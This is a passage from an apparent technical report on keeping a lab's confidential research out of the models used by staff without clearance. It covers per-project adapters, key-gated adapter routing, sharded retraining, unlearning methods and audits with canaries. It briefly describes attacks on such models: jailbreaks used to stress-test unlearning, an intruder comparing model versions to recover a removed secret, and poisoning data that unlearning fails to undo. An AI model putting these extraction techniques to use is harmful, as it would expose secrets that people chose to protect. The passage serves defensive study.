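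Zhang and colleagues argue that separating the knowledge itself is impractical because a model's knowledge is spread across the network and tangled up with its general abilities. That is a good reason to doubt that a lab could cleanly remove ALPINE from a model already trained on everything. It is a much weaker objection to adapters, because the lab keeps the knowledge separate from the start and never has to find it in the shared weights.

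### A key that selects the adapter

*Tokenized Key-Gated Adapter Routing* (Shaaban and Elmahallawy, 2026) presents LOCKET, which has features of both approaches. An organization trains a "revealing" adapter on its full data and a "defended" adapter on a version with personal details masked or otherwise protected. An authorized user's prompt begins with a secret key. A small neural network uses the model's hidden state at the key's position to choose which adapter answers. If the key is wrong or missing, the defended adapter answers.

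The key is hard to bypass. The model processes text from left to right, so nothing a user writes after the key can affect the hidden state at its position or make the system choose the other adapter. Shaaban and Elmahallawy tried all 128,259 tokens in a model's vocabulary in that position, and only the key unlocked the revealing adapter.

What an unauthorized user can learn depends on the defended adapter. Shaaban and Elmahallawy state that LOCKET "controls which adapter answers a request but not what that adapter has learned". In one experiment they trained separate revealing adapters on court cases, business reviews and Enron's emails, and one defended adapter on masked copies of all three. An attacker then tried to pick from a list of candidates the real name that belonged in a passage.

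For the court cases, the attack was right 29 percent of the time with the correct key and 12 percent with no valid key. It was still right 8 and 10 percent of the time with the keys for the reviews and the emails, whose adapters had never trained on the court cases. So most of the masked adapter's 12 percent probably came from clues in the passages rather than leaked names. Masking did less in another test, where the attack tried to tell whether a given document had been in the training data. The attack scored 0.69 against the revealing adapter and 0.63 against the masked one, where guessing would score 0.5. Training the masked adapter with differential privacy lowered the score to 0.50.

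Masking works much better for names than for research findings. If the lab gave Dr. Chen an adapter trained on masked ALPINE transcripts, the masking might hide the codeword and the learning rate, but the adapter might still teach her model to switch data mixes early. Giving her no ALPINE adapter would be safer.

The lab would then have little use for LOCKET's key either, because the login already identifies her and a simple table can list her adapters. If the lab stores its sessions, a key in the prompt may also end up in the transcript. Anyone who can read the transcript could then copy the key, and the lab might train its next model on it.

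LOCKET also shows that adapters can be small, since a deployment with two of them added about 66 megabytes of files to the model. To steal a leading lab's full model, a thief has to move an enormous amount of data past the lab's monitoring, while ALPINE's adapter might fit in a few email attachments. The lab should therefore encrypt each adapter separately and guard it as closely as the recipe.

### How later training undoes the separation

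Engineers often merge adapters into the base model, because a merged model runs slightly faster and is easier to deploy. If they merge ALPINE's and SUMMIT's adapters, they compute a new matrix for each layer:

new W = W + B₁A₁ + B₂A₂

The result is an ordinary set of weights with nothing for the loader to detach. If the lab then offers this model to SUMMIT, it has given Dr. Chen ALPINE's adapter in a different form. Someone with both the old and new weights can subtract one from the other to recover the combined correction. Averaging adapters offers no protection either. The averaged adapters in the AdapterSwap experiment performed badly, but that doesn't rule out someone extracting a secret from them.

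Sessions with two adapters attached cause a less obvious problem. If a researcher cleared for both ALPINE and SUMMIT works with both adapters for a day, the model may draw on either one in any answer, so the transcript needs both labels. The lab can't use the transcript to train either project's adapter, because most of each project's staff aren't cleared for the other project. It could train a new adapter for people with both clearances, but our lab would need 45 such adapters.

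All 90 researchers in our example have two clearances. If the loader always attached every adapter a researcher was cleared to use, every session would carry two labels, and the ten single-compartment adapters would have no new transcripts to train on. Someone would probably then propose relaxing the labels. The lab can avoid this by attaching one adapter per session and starting a new session when the researcher changes projects. It may lose little by doing so, since the combined adapters performed badly in most of these tests.

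An adapter is a correction to one particular W and won't work properly with a new one, so the lab has to train all ten adapters again whenever it replaces the base model. This is tedious but safe if the lab has kept the transcripts under their labels. The lab may be tempted to use distillation instead, in which a new model learns to imitate an old model's answers. If it collected answers from the old model with each of the ten adapters in turn and trained one successor on all of them, it would pool the compartments again without using any of the original transcripts.

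Distillation can keep compartments separate if each student learns only from answers meant for one compartment. Segal and colleagues suggest distilling DOMBA into a student model to avoid running two models for every question, though they haven't tested it. A lab with ten compartments would need ten students, and the expense might well lead a manager to ask why one student couldn't learn from all ten compartments.

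Ordinary work is the most likely way to lose the separation. For example, an ALPINE researcher uses the model, with ALPINE's adapter attached, to write a tool for restarting failed runs. The tool is useful, so she adds it to the company's shared code. One of its default settings is a peak learning rate of 0.00031. A few months later, the lab trains its next base model on the shared code, and the number goes into the weights that everyone uses. The loader can still block ALPINE's adapter for Dr. Chen, but the base model might now give her the learning rate without it.

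## Removing a compartment's secrets after training

ALPINE's learning rate is now in the base model because a shared tool used it as a default setting, and ALPINE's owner wants it removed. A lab can need to remove a secret even if nobody has made a mistake. It may have trained on a project's transcripts for months before deciding that the project needed a compartment, or it may want to give the whole company a model it trained for ALPINE's staff.

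Researchers call this kind of removal unlearning, and the data to be removed the forget set. Training is partly random, so the same data can produce many slightly different models. *Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2019) defines unlearning as successful if every possible model is exactly as likely as it would have been without the forget set. Differential privacy would meet this standard only at ε = 0, where a model couldn't learn anything from its data.

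### Retraining without the data

The surest method is to train the model again from scratch without the forget set. For a leading lab, that could mean repeating its most expensive training run. The lab can avoid most of the cost if it kept a copy of the weights from before ALPINE's data was added. For example, if the secrets entered during fine-tuning, the lab can go back to the base model and repeat only the fine-tuning. Without a saved copy, the lab has no similar shortcut, because each training step builds on all the earlier ones and nobody has an efficient way to calculate one transcript's effect and subtract it.

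Bourtoule and colleagues designed a training method, SISA, that makes such restarts cheap. The letters stand for sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated:

1. Divide the training data into separate shards.
2. Train one model on each shard, with no exchange between the models.
3. Within each shard, add the data one slice at a time, and save the weights before each new slice.
4. To answer a question, combine the models' answers, for example by majority vote.

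Suppose our lab had used SISA with one shard for each of its ten compartments, and ALPINE's shard held 10,000 transcripts in ten monthly slices. To remove ALPINE altogether, the lab would delete ALPINE's model and its saved copies. The other nine models would not need retraining.

To remove a single transcript from month 8, the lab restores the weights it saved after month 7. Each step of SISA trains on all the slices so far, so the lab has to repeat the steps for months 8, 9 and 10:

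8,000 + 9,000 + 10,000 = 27,000 transcripts

Training the whole shard took 1,000 + 2,000 + … + 10,000 = 55,000, so the lab saves about half the work on that shard.

Random shards would be almost useless here because each would contain about 1,000 of ALPINE's transcripts, so the lab would have to retrain all ten models to remove the compartment. Bourtoule and colleagues found that random sharding saves time only when the number of removals is less than three times the number of shards, which means fewer than 30 removals for our lab. They saved more time by grouping data according to how likely someone was to ask for its removal, and compartments are a natural way to group the transcripts.

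The speedups in their experiments were modest. With 20 shards of 50 slices each, SISA was 4.63 times as fast as full retraining on shopping records and 2.45 times as fast on photos of house numbers, and accuracy fell by less than 2 percentage points. On ImageNet, a much harder set of photos, it was only 1.36 times as fast, and accuracy fell by more than 19 points because each model was trained on too little data. Starting from a model already trained on other images reduced that drop to about 2 points.

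According to *Adaptive Machine Unlearning* (2021), SISA's guarantee covers only "non-adaptive" requests, in which people choose what to remove without looking at the models' answers. The guarantee would not cover a lab that removes transcripts because the recipe appeared in a model's answers during a test.

A separate adapter for each compartment works much like a SISA shard, with a shared base model to make up for the small amount of data. Deleting ALPINE's adapter takes seconds and removes everything the adapter learned, but the lab also has to find every backup and every model that an engineer merged the adapter into. To remove one transcript, the lab has to retrain ALPINE's adapter on the other 9,999. Neither method would solve the shared-tool problem, because that learning rate is in the base model. A lab has to choose SISA or adapters before it trains, so neither can help with a model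 that has already learned from all ten compartments at once.

### Changing the weights directly

Approximate unlearning starts from the trained model and adjusts its weights. The most direct version reverses ordinary training by raising the penalty on the forget set. Doing only this tends to damage the rest of the model, so a common method called gradient difference also keeps the penalty low on a retain set of material the model should still handle well. The software trains the model to minimize:

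−(penalty on the forget set) + α × (penalty on the retain set)

The number α sets the balance. In our case, the forget set might be ALPINE's transcripts, and the retain set might be SUMMIT's transcripts and some public text. A variant called maximum entropy trains the model to give every possible next token the same probability when it reads text from the forget set.

Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) trains the model to shift its hidden states in certain layers toward a random direction when it reads text from the forget set, and to keep them close to their original values on other text. Later layers then receive something like noise whenever ALPINE's work comes up.

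Two benchmarks, TOFU and MUSE, are widely used to compare such methods. TOFU uses biographies of invented authors, as *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) describes. A model is trained on the biographies and then made to forget some of them, and questions test what it still remembers and whether it has kept its general knowledge. MUSE uses news articles and books, and it has six criteria. Three are whether the model can still recite the forgotten text, answer questions about it, or reveal that it was in the training data. The other three are whether the model keeps its other abilities, and whether the method can handle large removals and repeated ones. A lab that kept creating compartments would need repeated removals.

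Good benchmark scores can be misleading. *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (2026) compared methods that change the weights with methods that only add instructions to the prompt. The prompt methods had scored well in the papers that introduced them, but their forgetting collapsed as the amount of material grew. Strong results on plain questions also didn't guarantee resistance to people trying to recover the information. *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* (2026) proposes two tougher measures. One is the highest score achieved by any of several jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's restrictions). The other uses harmless questions closely related to the forgotten subject. For ALPINE, those might be questions about published work on unstable training, which SUMMIT's staff are entitled to ask.

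### Hidden facts and deleted facts

A model that no longer gives the right answer may have lost the fact, or it may only have stopped using it. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, devised a way to tell the difference. They chose facts that don't help in guessing one another, such as the years of unrelated events, and tried to make a model unlearn all of them. They then retrained the model on four-fifths of the facts and tested it on the rest. The retraining couldn't teach the model the remaining facts, so if it could answer questions about them again, the information must still have been in the weights.

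They did this mainly with Llama 3 8B, using 628 facts for retraining and 157 for testing. They tried gradient difference, RMU and training on wrong answers, with settings that lowered the model's accuracy on other material by at most 5 percent. Three of their four sets of facts came from the model's original training: dates of twentieth-century events, general exam questions, and questions about dangerous knowledge. On these, the unlearned models recovered at least 88 percent of the accuracy that the original model had after the same retraining. Even when they made RMU strong enough to badly damage the model's other knowledge, retraining still brought back most of the dates.

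The fourth set, which is closer to our lab's situation, consisted of invented people's birth years that the model had learned in fine-tuning. RMU still hid most of them rather than deleting them, but the recovery rate with the other two methods was under 35 percent. A model that had never seen the birth years answered up to 31.2 percent correctly after the same retraining, so these two methods may have deleted nearly everything.

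That is the most encouraging result in this literature for a lab that fine-tunes on transcripts, but it comes from a single set of simple facts. Deeb and Roger warn that unlearning may look more robust than it is when the facts were learned in fine-tuning. They also built a model that was certain to retain the birth years, by training the lower half of its layers on them and then changing only the upper half during unlearning. Its accuracy on the birth years it was meant to forget fell to 35 percent, and retraining quickly raised it to 83 percent. A model can therefore score low right after unlearning and still hold nearly all of the information.

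The timing of the fine-tuning matters too. Yu, He and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, fine-tuned models with 1 to 14 billion parameters on the same four datasets in four different orders. They then made each model unlearn one of the datasets. Unlearning was usually slowest when that dataset had come last, as ALPINE's newest secrets would in a model with monthly updates. (The models were unlearning polite refusals, so secrets might behave differently.)

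Yu and colleagues also proved, for a simplified linear model, that a method that looks only at the forget set can't reliably match retraining. Two models that learned the same data in different orders have slightly different weights. Each unlearning step multiplies part of that difference by at least some factor 1 + ρ. If ρ is 0.1, the difference after 50 steps is:

1.1⁵⁰ ≈ 117 times as large

Two models that far apart can't both behave like the same retrained model. The proof doesn't cover methods that also use the retain set, such as gradient difference, or training designed for removal, such as SISA.

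More recent work has mostly added to the doubts. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* reports that sensitive information can remain in a model's hidden states after it has disappeared from the answers. It also cites attacks that recover such information by asking the same question many times. *REBEL* (2026) lists ordinary engineering steps that can undo unlearning, including later fine-tuning on harmless data and quantization, which stores the weights less precisely to make the model cheaper to run. If a lab removed ALPINE's recipe and later quantized the model, the recipe could become recoverable again. A survey, *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), says it is unresolved whether current methods eliminate knowledge or merely suppress it.

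### Distilling the unlearned model

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, showed that correct behavior isn't enough to establish that a model has unlearned something, and found a remedy. They trained one small model on equal amounts of English and Korean, and another on English alone. Then they trained the bilingual model to copy the English-only model's outputs until the two behaved almost identically. Judged by its answers, the bilingual model had completely unlearned Korean, but when they fine-tuned both models on Korean, it learned the language much faster than the English-only model did.

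A third model started from random weights and copied the same outputs. It learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model. The bilingual model's leftover Korean was in its weights but not in its outputs, so a model trained only on those outputs didn't learn it.

A lab that needs unlearning has no clean model to copy, so Lee and colleagues first applied an ordinary unlearning method and then distilled the result into a fresh model. This made the forgotten abilities much harder to relearn, sometimes nearly as hard as if the training data had been perfectly filtered. It worked less well when the initial unlearning had gone badly.

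The drawback is cost, since the lab has to train another model from random weights. Lee and colleagues offer a cheaper version, UNDO, which damages the unlearned model and then repairs it by distillation:

damaged weights = (1 − α) × unlearned weights + α × β × random noise

Here α sets how much of the old model to erase, and β sets the strength of the noise. More damage makes the unlearning harder to reverse, but the repair takes longer. At its strongest setting, UNDO was as robust as retraining on perfectly filtered data and used 60 to 80 percent of the computing power. People also had to label only 0.01 percent of the training data.

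Those figures come from models with about 100 million parameters. On Gemma-2-2B, a Google model with about 2 billion, a milder setting made dangerous knowledge harder to recover but lowered the model's score on a general-knowledge test by 4.88 percent on average. Other methods had a similar trade-off on this model. The researchers suspect they distilled too little, since they used only 0.015 percent as much text as the model's original training.

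For our lab, UNDO makes the most sense if a secret entered early and no useful copy of the weights exists. If the secrets came in with the transcripts, repeating the fine-tuning without ALPINE probably takes less compute and is certainly cleaner.

Distillation also copies whatever the unlearned model still does. If that model writes 0.00031 into configuration files when nobody has mentioned ALPINE, the new model will learn to do the same. Lee and colleagues removed a language, two kinds of arithmetic and knowledge of dangerous subjects, all far larger targets than a 33-byte recipe.

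### When the secret has spread

All of these methods need a forget set, and ALPINE's transcripts are only part of it. If the lab retrains without the transcripts but leaves the shared tool's code in the training data, it has unlearned them perfectly by the strict definition, but Dr. Chen may still get the learning rate. The lab has to search the rest of the training data for ALPINE's secrets, which is the same task as filtering before training and carries the same risk of missing some.

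Approximate methods also have trouble with secrets that agents have stated in many ways. *Protecting Sensitive Knowledge Under LLM Unlearning* (2026) points out that a removal can work for one wording of a question and fail for another with the same meaning. Yu and colleagues found that when unlearning made a sentence less likely, the probability sometimes moved to paraphrases of it. A model might stop advising people to "switch to the second data mix earlier" and start telling them to "bring the new blend forward". The lab could include more wordings in the forget set, but unlearning can also damage knowledge related to its target, and ALPINE's rule about code is very close to things SUMMIT's staff know from their own work.

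Removing a compartment's secrets gets harder the longer the lab waits. Suppose the lab first trained on ALPINE's transcripts in its January update and decides in June that the project needs a compartment. It restores December's weights and repeats the updates without ALPINE's sessions. But since January, agents in every team have used models trained on ALPINE's transcripts. Transcripts labeled SUMMIT from February to June may therefore contain parts of ALPINE's recipe, as may any code those agents wrote. The lab has to search five months of work from the whole company or leave it out of the training data. It also has to replace any smaller models it distilled from the monthly versions.

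Removing a secret can itself reveal it. According to *Textual Unlearning Gives a False Sense of Unlearning*, an attacker who compares a model before and after unlearning may find it easier to work out what the developer wanted to hide. Suppose an intruder used Dr. Chen's login to query both versions and compared the probabilities they assigned to the 450 possible learning rates. If 0.00031 had dropped from first place to last while the others barely moved, the intruder would have the answer. The lab should withdraw the old version before it releases the new one.

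### Checking that a secret is gone

The lab can prepare for a removal by planting canaries, such as six-digit run numbers, in ALPINE's transcripts before training. After a successful removal, the exposure of a memorized run number should typically fall from about 20 bits to about 1. Numbers the model had never seen would have randomly scattered ranks, so if twenty canaries all rank near the bottom, with exposures near zero, the method has suppressed them instead of deleting them.

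Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend using canaries at ISL4 to trace leaks. A lab makes slightly altered versions of a training recipe or an internal document and watches for them outside authorized channels. If each compartment has its own canaries, a canary in a model's answer also identifies the compartment it came from.

A made-up number may be easier to remove than a habit, however. In *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, Pawelczyk, Sekhari and colleagues tested unlearning on image classifiers and language models whose training data contained examples designed to corrupt their behavior. Even with a fairly large computing budget, the methods failed to undo the corruption. These methods had done well in other evaluations, including membership tests, which try to tell whether a given example was in the training data. Our lab could also plant a harmless habit,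 such as an odd way of naming folders in ALPINE's sessions, and check whether the model still follows it after the removal.

Membership tests have another weakness here. Deeb and Roger point out that these tests measure whether a particular text was in the training data, not whether the model has the knowledge in it. A test might correctly find no trace of ALPINE's transcripts in a model that learned the rule from SUMMIT's.

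The lab could also run Deeb and Roger's recovery test on ALPINE's own secrets. It would retrain the model on most of them and ask about the rest. The settings in a recipe depend on one another, so a model might infer some of the missing ones. To allow for this, the lab would need to retrain, in the same way, a model that had never learned from ALPINE. Anyone running the test would need clearance for ALPINE, and the lab would have to destroy the retrained models afterward.

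The most direct check is to compare the unlearned model with one retrained without the forget set. Ribero's *New framework for auditing machine unlearning* (Google, June 2026) reports that three of four approximate unlearning methods failed a test of this kind. The results come from *Regularized f-Divergence Kernel Tests* (2026), by Ribero, Schrab and Gretton. They trained a small image classifier and used simplified versions of the four methods to make it forget ten randomly chosen images. They first checked whether its outputs differed statistically from a retrained model's.

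That check was too strict, because it also flagged models that the researchers had properly retrained with slightly different settings. They replaced it with a relative test, which a model passes if:

distance to the retrained model ≤ distance to the original model

| Model | Flagged by the strict test | Flagged by the relative test |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned further | 100% | 100% |
| Pruned (some weights removed) | 100% | 100% |
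| Selective synaptic dampening (some weights weakened) | 100% | 100% |
| Trained on random labels | 100% | 0% |
| Retrained with half as many steps | 100% | 0% |
| Retrained with a different batch size | 100% | 0% |

Ribero and colleagues stress that they were evaluating the test, and that ranking the methods would require more careful versions of them. The experiment also didn't use a language model. Ribero adds that a model can never perfectly forget data through changes to its current weights alone, a broader claim than Yu and colleagues proved.

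The relative test is also weak evidence that a research secret is gone, since a model could be much closer to the retrained version overall and still contain 33 bytes of ALPINE's recipe. And a lab that has already retrained the full model for comparison can release that one instead. It would be more practical to test a removal method on a small model first, where retraining takes less compute. Larger models memorize more, though, so success on the small model wouldn't guarantee success on the large one. Approximate unlearning may still make accidental leaks less likely, but the lab should keep ALPINE's label on the weights, so Dr. Chen still can't have a login.
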